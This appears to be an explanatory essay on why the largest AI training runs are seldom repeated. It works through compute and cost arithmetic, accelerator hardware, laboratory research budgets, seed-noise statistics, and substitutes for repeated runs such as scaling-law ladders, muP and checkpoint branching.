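# Why the largest AI training runs are rarely repeated, and how accelerator hardware sets the pace of research

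## What a frontier training run is and what repeating it would mean

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. Training software measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next sample. A training run is the whole process, from the random values to the finished model, and the largest runs of their time are called frontier runs. The research group Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if, at its release, it was among the five largest by computing used in training.

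Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) observe in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that state-of-the-art models need tens of thousands of chips to train in a reasonable time. A run can occupy those chips for weeks or months, and a laboratory usually does each run only once. If it has changed the data, the architecture and the training method since its last flagship model, it seldom reruns the old recipe alongside the new one to find out which change helped. Why are repeats so rare, which hardware changes would make them easier, and how far does the supply of hardware set the pace of AI research as a whole?

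### From text to a finished model

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, the model predicts the next token across trillions of them. The loss measures how wrong its predictions are. For each batch, often millions of tokens, the software computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change as each parameter changes. It then updates all the parameters together in one gradient step.

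The steps have to happen in order, because the errors on each batch depend on the parameters that the previous batch produced. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note a similar dependence inside the model, where each layer needs the output of the layer before it. Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 4 million tokens a batch, that is about 3.75 million steps.

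In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage trains models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

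*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, gives figures from the same essay that show how much the second stage contributes. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same pre-training loss, about 0.904, and o3's is barely lower at 0.902. On a composite capability index that Anthropic uses internally, the three models score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. So a laboratory that repeated only the pre-training of o3 would reproduce just part of what made o3 good.

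Pre-training is still the stage that companies schedule by date. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming part of building a model, and reports that Anthropic has moved the pre-training of its next flagship from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen safeguards. The company continued smaller experiments in the meantime.

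### Counting the arithmetic

Almost all the computation in training is matrix multiplication, which makes it easy to count. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the computer's format for fractions. In a dense model, every token uses every parameter. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2 FLOP per parameter.

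The backward pass, which finds the gradient, costs twice as much. For every matrix product on the way forward there are two on the way back. One gives the gradient for the layer's own parameters. The other gives the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs for its own calculation. Two operations forward and four backward make six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

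This estimate goes back to OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still treats two FLOP per parameter for the forward pass and four for the backward pass as the usual convention. For Llama 3 70B, the estimate gives 6 × 70 billion, or 4.2 × 10^11, FLOP per token, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP over 15 trillion tokens.

The rule ignores attention, the comparisons that a model makes between the tokens of a text, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the ratio of this compute to the rest as T/8D, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the width of the model's layers. With a width of about 8,000, attention takes as much compute as everything else only at around 64,000 tokens, so the omission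 is small for most pre-training. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so the parameters to count are the ones the token uses, which may be a small part of the total. The rule fits reinforcement learning least well, since the model has to generate its attempts before anything can learn from them.

Training compute grows faster than model size because larger models also need more text. In a keynote for chip designers, Shazeer (2025) said it grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the tokens, takes a hundred times the arithmetic. One old Google chip can train a billion-parameter model on a billion tokens in a day. Training a hundred-billion-parameter model on a hundred billion tokens in a week would, according to Shazeer's slide, "need a supercomputer".

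Frontier runs are now far larger than that. The largest Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though the record is incomplete because developers publish few such numbers. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Some leading models use less compute than the largest runs; according to Kaplan's account in IT之家, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP.

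### The machine from the inside out

This work runs on accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google makes tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon makes Trainium. The designs differ, but their layouts are similar enough that one chip can serve as a guide to the others. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, gives a full set of figures for Google's TPU v5p.

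The arithmetic units at the centre of a TPU form square grids, 128 cells on a side. Each cell holds a parameter, multiplies it by incoming data, adds the result to a running sum and passes the sum to the next cell. The whole chip can perform 4.59 × 10^14 FLOP per second, as long as numbers keep arriving.

Memory keeps the arithmetic units supplied with numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the chip, holds the parameters and the intermediate values of the calculation. A TPU v5p has 96 gigabytes of HBM, which delivers about 2.5 trillion bytes per second. A small memory on the chip itself, next to the arithmetic units, is some 22 times faster. The chip copies the next blocks of numbers into it from HBM while multiplying the current ones. The copying can keep up when the matrices are large, because multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations but moves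 only about n² numbers, so each number fetched is used in many operations.

No single accelerator can finish a frontier run in a human lifetime, so many must be networked together. A scale-up domain is the group of chips joined by the fastest links. For the TPU v5p, it is a pod of up to 8,960 chips, each wired to six neighbours along three axes. Each chip's links carry about 100 billion bytes per second along each axis, which is roughly 25 times slower than HBM. Nvidia's domains are smaller, but any GPU in one can reach any other in a single hop. The scale-out network is the ordinary data-centre network that joins domains into a cluster. It carries around 25 billion bytes per second for each host computer, and on a TPU v5p four chips share one host.

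Each layer outward is larger and slower than the one inside it, and training has to use all of them constantly. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of every step, the chips pool their gradients before any of them updates its parameters, as *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* in How To Scale Your Model describes. Chips do no arithmetic while they wait for data, and utilisation measures the resulting loss. Google introduced the standard measure, model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), and defined it as the speed at which a system processes training data divided by the speed it would reach if every chip ran at its theoretical peak.

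### How long a run takes

These quantities fit into one formula:

time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, expresses the same relationship as hardware throughput × time = 6 × parameters × tokens.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators would take about 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Each H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so the cluster would deliver about 4 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second and finish in 2.5 million seconds. The run would use about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost between $105 million and $210 million at the hourly prices that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume for a closely related chip.

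Forty per cent is somewhat optimistic. For that related chip, which has the same peak speed but slower memory and links, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent in pre-training and much less in reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating text. At 20 per cent, the 29-day run would take 58 days. Even at 40 per cent, a run the size of Grok 4's would take almost five months on the same cluster.

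The number of chips mainly determines how long a run takes. How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* estimates that a full pod of 8,960 chips at 40 per cent utilisation would train Llama 3 70B in 44 days, at about one gradient step per second. The model and its working data would fit into the memory of just 225 chips, but those would need 1,752 days, nearly five years. One chip running at its full peak would take 435 years. The chip-hours barely change as long as utilisation holds, so a laboratory with a tenth of the chips could still make the run in ten times as long. Few laboratories are willing to wait that long when the largest runs grow fivefold a year.

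The same growth makes old frontier runs easier to repeat. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) compares the largest site of December 2025 with the run behind GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. A run of that size was at the frontier less than three years earlier, and this one site could do more than 20 of them a month. The rarity of repeats therefore applies to whichever runs are largest at the time, which is when repeating them would be most useful.

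### Four meanings of "repeat"

People who say that a result ought to be repeated may have quite different experiments in mind.

The strictest kind of repetition is a bit-for-bit rerun, with the same code, the same data in the same order, the same random numbers and the same rounding at every addition, so that every parameter of the second model exactly matches the first. An auditor or an engineer hunting a bug would want this to check whether the machine did what the code specified, or whether a faulty chip or an unrecorded intervention altered the result. It doesn't show how much of the result was due to chance, because it repeats the same random choices.

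To measure how much a recipe's results vary by chance, a laboratory repeats the run with the same recipe but a different random seed, the number the software uses to generate the model's starting values and the order of the data. The difference between the two models' scores gives a rough estimate of that variation, which a single run cannot provide.

In an ablation, the laboratory removes or replaces one component, such as a new data source, holds everything else fixed and trains again to learn whether that component caused the improvement. Researchers want this kind of repeat most often. It depends on the seed experiment, because a gain of one point means little if new seeds alone move the score by two. Testing one component with two runs that include it and two that don't would take the 100,000-chip cluster 117 days.

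In an outside replication, a different group tries to get the same result from the published description, using its own code and hardware and usually its own data. Success is good evidence that the finding does not depend on some undocumented habit of the original team. Failure is harder to interpret, because the description may have been incomplete or the second team less skilled.

Outsiders may also pay less than the original laboratory did. Denain and Wu reason that if most of a developer's research compute goes into finding out what works, a competitor who already knows can reach similar results for a fraction of the cost. But a competitor can reach similar results without replicating the experiment. Denain and Wu mention that it can catch up by training on the leading model's outputs, and Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges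 from Claude for that purpose. A model trained this way could match the original's scores without testing any part of the original recipe.

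## What one repeat costs and why laboratories seldom pay it

A run of 10^26 FLOP costs $105 million to $210 million, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and Denain and Wu's rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Repeating it with a new random seed costs the same, because the code and prepared data can be reused but all the computation must be redone. The four runs needed to test one component would cost $420 million to $840 million, or three quarters of that if the original counts as one of them.

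### The price of a large run

Utilisation affects the cost of a run as much as the rental price does. Halving it from 40 to 20 per cent doubles the cost. Reinforcement learning can raise the cost further because its utilisation is lower. If half of the 10^26 FLOP went into pre-training at 40 per cent utilisation and half into reinforcement learning at 10 per cent, the pre-training would take 35 million chip-hours and the reinforcement learning 140 million. The total rent would be roughly $260 million to $530 million.

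Many current models need less than this. Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP, a figure that covers both stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also quotes Kaplan as saying that many of the models "used considerably less". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports. Some of the models trained with under 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier.

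"Most" leaves room for bigger runs. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user replying to backslashN, suspects that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models went above 10^26. Nesov guesses that the flagship whose pre-training Anthropic has put off until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. Before the disclosure Nesov had expected 6 × 10^27, counted in a less precise number format, so outside guesses about unannounced runs can be wrong by a large factor. At 40 per cent utilisation on H100s and the same rental prices, one repeat at each of these sizes would cost:

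| Run | Training compute | Chip-hours | Rent for one repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $105–210 million |
| Grok 4, on Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 350 million | $0.5–1.1 billion |
| Anthropic's next flagship, on Nesov's guess | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.05 billion | $1.6–3.2 billion |

The last row is probably too high, because a run in 2027 would use newer chips that do more arithmetic per dollar.

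In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 to 2024 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), or about a thousandfold over the eight years. They studied 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For each run, they counted the share of the hardware's value that it used up, added 23 per cent for networking, and then added the cost of electricity.

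When the runs were priced at cloud rental rates instead, costs grew at a similar rate, 2.6 times a year, but were about twice as high on average. A laboratory that owns its chips may therefore pay closer to half the rental prices in the table. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend held. Grok 4 already cost close to that much at rental prices.

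They also estimated the full development cost, including experiments and staff pay, of four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Chips, servers and networking made up 47 to 67 per cent of the cost, research staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. A repeat avoids most of the staff cost, because the researchers have already chosen the training method and written the code. A team at Meta built OPT-175B to try to replicate GPT-3, so at least one company has paid to replicate another's very large model.

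### A small part of the research budget

Laboratories spend far more on research computing than on the runs that produce their released models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. About $500 million of that, or 9.6 per cent by their more exact figure, went into the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. On these numbers, the company could have repeated all of that year's final runs once by spending about a tenth more on research compute.

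2024 might have been an unusual year for OpenAI, so Denain and Wu looked for the same pattern in two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In the year each disclosed, final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million.

The spending totals come from the companies, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu started with the training compute of the models each company released over one year. That year began one quarter after the start of the spending period, to allow for the gap between training and release. They converted FLOP into dollars using assumed utilisation and rental prices, and ran the calculation 50,000 times, varying the uncertain quantities.

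These estimates are uncertain. One MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of the company's estimated training total, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5. That is a low estimate, because the research total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's spending figure leaves out hardware that the company owns, so its real share may be lower than 12.3 per cent. Final runs also account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to make up most of the spending at any of the three companies.

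DeepSeek's much-quoted price for training its V3 model leaves out the same expenses. In December 2024 the Chinese developer reported that the training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, which it priced at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. Its technical report explicitly excluded earlier research and ablations, and the total contains no salaries either, though many readers took it for the cost of creating the model. If final runs took up the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, its research compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million, but DeepSeek has not published the share. However, $5.6 million is about right as the price of a repeat, because someone who already had DeepSeek's code, data and settings would have needed only the chip-hours.

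A repeat looks cheaper still next to Anthropic's compute bill, which came to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down that bill using the prospectus (S-1) the company filed with the US securities regulator before going public in November 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion. The outlet estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, and that training, research and the company's internal use of Claude cost at least $5.93 billion.

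A repeat at $105 million to $210 million would be 2 to 4 per cent of that $5.93 billion, or three to six days' worth. The matching estimate for the first half of 2025 was $1.2 billion, of which the same repeat would have taken 9 to 18 per cent. Anthropic is not short of cash either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before the share sale.

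### What else the chips could do

A laboratory can't quickly turn money into chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more per unit when it needs extra at short notice. By the outlet's count, Anthropic has signed up for roughly $800 billion of future capacity. Under its largest contracts with Google and Amazon, it owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips. Repeating a run on chips already under contract would therefore add very little to the bill. The main loss would be the other work those chips would have done.

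Anthropic manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so a repeat competes with everything else the company does. The same 70 million chip-hours could instead run a hundred experiments at 1 per cent of the size, or ten at 10 per cent. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* says that, when choosing among such experiments, the company may pass over an interesting question if the answer would do little to improve Claude. Findings that pass this test go to the people who decide on the big runs, and help reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute.

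A full repeat can start only after the laboratory has chosen the recipe and paid for the first run, so its result can affect only later decisions. To justify using the chips, it would have to improve those decisions more than a hundred smaller experiments on the same chips would. That could happen if the laboratory planned to reuse the recipe at much greater scale and suspected that the first result was a fluke. But recipes change between flagship models, which makes a precise measurement of the old recipe less useful.

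A laboratory may not have enough chips to repeat its very largest runs. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, which he told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, "would be pretty irresponsible". According to one estimate in the same article, 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute goes to serving users. That would leave about 280,000 GPUs for everything else, of which the run would take about 250,000. OpenAI could not have done a second run at the same time without cutting service to users, and doing one afterwards would have stopped nearly all its other large experiments for another three months.

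Safety research draws on the same research compute. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used 6 per cent of its AI research compute for safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). If that week was typical of the half-year, and the percentage applies to the whole $5.93 billion, safety work received about $360 million of compute. Repeating one 10^26-FLOP run would use 30 to 60 per cent of that amount. Anthropic released the figure with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, its proposal to track how laboratories allocate compute. If companies adopted the idea and listed repeated runs separately, outsiders could see how rare repeats are.

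Taking the chips from customers would cost a company revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving compute, so each dollar of that compute brought in almost $7. At that rate, moving $105 million to $210 million of compute from serving to a repeat would forgo $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion in sales. The loss would probably be smaller, because the company could cut its least profitable uses first. But Anthropic's S-1 describes an environment "where customer demand exceeds available compute", and even at a third of the average rate, the lost sales would exceed the rent. Compute as a whole, including research, brings in less, at a little over two dollars per dollar spent. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion against $5.6 billion of compute.

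Delay can cost more than either. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Mowshowitz regards that quarter's growth as disappointing and thinks the company's models had compared poorly with rivals' for a time. If a better model raised revenue by 5 per cent (an illustrative figure), holding it back for a month to repeat the run would cost $280 million. A laboratory can avoid this by releasing the first model and repeating the run afterwards, but the repeat then delays the next model.

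Laboratories do sometimes accept delay. Anthropic has postponed its next flagship by at least six weeks, which is longer than the 29 days a 10^26-FLOP run takes on 100,000 H100s. But the company is using the time for safeguards, and has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and compliance. According to UA.News, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that continuing smaller-scale research would make up for part of the lost time. A full repeat on the same chips would use computing time that could otherwise go to that research.

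### Why it pays to wait

Even a laboratory with idle chips would have a reason to put off a repeat. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, and that a dollar of hardware buys about 1.35 times as much arithmetic as it did the year before. Together, these gains make a given result about four times cheaper every year. If a model costs $210 million to train today, an equally capable one would cost about $52 million to train a year from now.

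A faithful repeat gets cheaper much more slowly than a new model of the same quality, because it has to keep the old algorithms and benefits only from improvements in hardware. Its price falls from $210 million to about $156 million over the year, and a chip shortage can raise rental prices enough to cancel even that saving for a while. Waiting therefore saves much less for a laboratory that wants to find out how far luck affected the first model than for one that only wants a second model as good as the first.

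The same trends limit how long any single run should last. Suppose a laboratory wants a model by a fixed date and cannot change its chips or algorithms once the run has started. If it starts early, it gets more training time. If it starts late, it gets better chips and algorithms. Write L for the length of the run, and g for the continuous yearly rate at which the useful compute from a fixed budget grows. "Useful" here counts a gain in algorithms as if it were extra arithmetic. A run that starts a time L before the deadline proceeds at a speed proportional to e^(−gL), and it continues for a time L, so:

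total useful compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

The slope of this expression is (1 − gL) × e^(−gL). It is positive when L is shorter than 1/g and negative when L is longer, so the total peaks at L = 1/g.

With Epoch AI's estimates, useful compute grows 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times a year. The continuous growth rate g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4 a year, so the best run length, 1/g, is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months and rounds the central estimate to nine months, which would correspond to growth of about 3.8 times a year. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would fall to 5.7 months. At the central estimate, a run of six or twelve months still gets about 94 per cent of the maximum, while a run of three months gets 67 per cent.

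During a run of the best length, the useful compute that a budget buys grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A laboratory that repeated such a run immediately, with the old algorithms on the old chips, would give up a new run with 2.7 times as much useful compute. After a four-month run, the factor is 1.6. A laboratory gives up less by repeating a shorter run, which is one reason repeats are easier to justify for small models.

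Frontier runs have been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year according to a trend Epoch AI fitted to 38 large language models released since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach their longest sensible length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once they reach that limit, developers will need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate. Two consecutive runs of 8.6 months would occupy a cluster for more than 17 months.

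The calculation assumes that the recipe and the chips are fixed at the start, which isn't always true in practice. Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips during a run with some engineering effort, so it leaves growing budgets out of its main estimate. Nesov infers from loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic that both probably continue pre-training existing models instead of always starting from scratch. This would reduce the pressure to keep runs short, but it would also make a full repeat longer, because the laboratory would have to repeat each earlier stage of training in order.

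## What a single large run cannot show, and how smaller runs stand in for repeats

A laboratory that trains its flagship model only once has one score for that recipe. The usual measure of scatter, the standard deviation, is undefined for a single run because it divides by the number of runs minus one. Developers often publish an error bar anyway, but it usually covers only the chance variation in which questions were on the test. For a model that gets 80 per cent of a 500-question benchmark right, that standard error is about 1.8 points. A longer test would shrink it but would not show how a second model, trained from a different seed, would have scored.

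### How many runs a comparison needs

To test whether a new data source improves a score, a team can train n models with the source and n without, each from its own seed, and compare the two average scores. Let δ be the true effect of the new data, and let σ be the seed noise, which is the standard deviation of scores between runs that differ only in their seed. Each average has a standard error of σ/√n, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

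By convention, researchers count a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. That means a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. They also want a good chance, conventionally 80 per cent, of detecting an effect that exists, and for that the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So δ must equal 2.80 × σ√(2/n), which rearranges to:

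runs per arm = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

For a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, at the rental prices and 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, the requirement looks like this:

| True effect | Runs per arm | Total runs | Rent | Time on one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the seed noise | 4 | 8 | $0.8–1.7 billion | 8 months |
| Equal to the seed noise | 16 | 32 | $3.4–6.7 billion | 2.6 years |
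| Half the seed noise | 64 | 128 | $13–27 billion | 10 years |

The top row slightly understates the number of runs needed, because the formula assumes that the team already knows σ. A team that has to estimate σ from the same few runs needs six per arm instead of four.

With one run per arm, an effect has to be about four times the seed noise to be detectable, and the team has to estimate that noise from another source. Comparing a new flagship model with the previous one is this kind of experiment, with the added problem that dozens of components changed between the two.

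Small experiments need little enough compute to repeat, but laboratories run so many that some useless changes will seem to help by chance. If a team tests 100 useless changes at the 5 per cent significance level, about five will show a significant difference, and two or three of those will look like improvements. A team that adopts every apparent improvement without a second test will gradually fill its training recipe with changes that do nothing.

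### How much small models vary

In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) directly measured how training varies with the random seed, which set both the starting parameters and the order of the data. They trained five sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, from nine new seeds each. The models ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the original runs brought the total to fifty. Training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed, but a few runs were clear outliers.

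This is more reassuring about typical runs than about any particular one. The sample-size formula assumes well-behaved noise, but an occasional outlier can cause a larger error than the standard deviation suggests. The outliers were easy to spot among ten runs of each size, whereas a laboratory with one run has nothing to compare it with. All fifty runs together, at about 300 billion tokens each, took roughly 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, or about 0.01 per cent of a 10^26-FLOP run.

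Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, looked for ways to make small experiments more reliable. Their *Signal and Noise* covers 30 benchmarks and 375 open models of 60 million to 32 billion parameters. They defined a benchmark's signal as how well it separates better models from worse ones, and its noise as how much a model's score varies between nearby training steps. Benchmarks with a high signal-to-noise ratio were more reliable for making decisions at small scale.

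Some of the remedies tested take almost no extra computation. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints (saved copies of the model) reduced the noise. So did scoring the probability that a model gave to the right answer, instead of marking the answer right or wrong. The number of runs needed depends on the square of the noise, so halving the noise cuts the runs to a quarter. But checkpoints from one run share a starting point and a data order, so the variation among them may not include differences that would appear in a second full run.

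People repeat training runs when they are cheap. The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Anyone claiming a record has to submit enough runs to show, at the 1 per cent significance level, that the average loss meets the target. One run takes a few minutes on eight H100s. No developer has published a comparable set of frontier runs, so outsiders have to estimate how much results vary between repeated runs at that scale from models that cost thousands of times less to train.

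### Extrapolating from a ladder of small runs

The most important substitute for repeating a large run is a forecast based on smaller ones. If a laboratory can predict the large run's loss, it can compare the actual result with that prediction.

The forecast quantity is usually the loss, also called log-perplexity, on text kept out of the training data. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 0.91, for example, means that the geometric average of those probabilities is about 40 per cent.

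Across many orders of magnitude, this loss follows a simple curve, known as a scaling law:

loss = E + A × (training compute)^(−α)

E is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α determine how far the model's loss is above E and how fast that gap shrinks as compute increases. To use the law, a team fixes a recipe and trains a series of models, each with perhaps ten times the compute of the one before. It adjusts the size, data and settings of each model by the same rules, so that each is a small version of the planned run. Then it fits E, A and α to the measured losses and uses the resulting curve to predict the loss of the large run. To test a component, it trains one series with the component and one without, and compares the two curves.

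The ladder costs very little. Four runs of 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP add up to 0.11 per cent of a 10^26-FLOP run, or about $120,000 to $230,000 in rent at the same utilisation. The weak point is the distance between the top rung and the target. Here are two curves with different floors (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Training compute | Floor of 0.6 | Floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
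| 10^20 FLOP | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.077 | 1.081 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.979 | 0.982 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.751 | 0.729 |

Across the ladder of smaller runs, the two curves never differ by more than 0.005, so a little noise could make either one fit. At 10^26 FLOP they differ by 0.022. The loss floor for real text is unknown. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists this among the weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, and adds that near the floor, small reductions in loss will correspond to larger leaps in ability.

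Some forecasts have worked very well. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) described fitting this kind of curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any partial results from it, the company used the curve to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code. The actual loss was close to the prediction.

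Meta used ladders of smaller models to choose the size of the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. It trained models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated to find the best size for a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also forecast the score on a science exam, using compute to predict the probability the model would assign to the right answers, then using that probability to predict accuracy. According to Meta's 2024 report on the models, this forecast extrapolated across four orders of magnitude and only slightly underestimated the final score. The method is still in use. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

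A run that follows its predicted curve probably had no serious bug and no very unlucky seed, which is much of what a laboratory would learn from repeating it. If the run misses the curve, the laboratory can't tell from the forecast whether the cause was a bad seed, a bug, or a curve that bends at large scale.

Choosing between recipes is harder than forecasting the result of one, because the differences between them are small. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues, also at Ai2, trained models of many sizes on 25 collections of text to find out how often a small experiment picks the collection that is better at a larger scale. Rankings at 150 million parameters matched those at a billion for about 80 per cent of pairs of collections. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried beat this comparison for the same compute. About one decision in five was wrong even though the larger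 models took only about 40 times the compute of the smaller ones, a far smaller gap than the one between a typical ladder and a frontier run.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A ladder of runs works only if each run has good settings. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. A learning rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high can make training break down. The best value normally changes with model size, and finding it by trial at full size would mean repeating the large run several times.

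Maximal update parametrisation, usually written μP, is a set of rules that keeps the best settings nearly constant as a model gets wider, with each layer handling more numbers at once. A single output of a layer is a sum of n inputs, each multiplied by its own parameter. At the start of training the parameters are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only with √n. Starting the parameters at a size proportional to 1/√n keeps the output steady at any width.

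With Adam, the standard update method, each update moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. These moves all respond to the same inputs, so their effects on the output mostly add up instead of cancelling. The change in the output therefore grows with the width n times the learning rate. If a team doubles the width without changing the learning rate, each step changes the output twice as much. To prevent this, the team can make the learning rate of the hidden layers proportional to 1/n. A rate of 0.01 that works best at a width of 256 becomes about 0.0003 at a width of 8,192. The input and output layers follow different rules.

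In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested the method by tuning a model with 40 million parameters and using its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published version of GPT-3 at that size. Tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the final pre-training. The theory covers changes in width, but they had only experimental evidence that the settings carry over when depth, batch size or length of training changes, and only within a moderate range.

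### Branching from one checkpoint

A team can leave some questions until most of the training is done. It can then copy one checkpoint several times and briefly continue training each copy on a different mixture of data. The copies share almost all their training, so the comparison needs little extra compute.

To judge new data sources for Llama 3, Meta took a half-trained model of 8 billion parameters and trained it on 40 billion more tokens, with 30 per cent of the weight on the new source and the rest on the usual mixture, while steadily lowering the learning rate to zero. A high learning rate keeps the parameters bouncing around, which hides small differences between models, and lowering it lets them settle. At six FLOP per parameter per token, each of these short runs took about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, under 0.3 per cent of what training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take.

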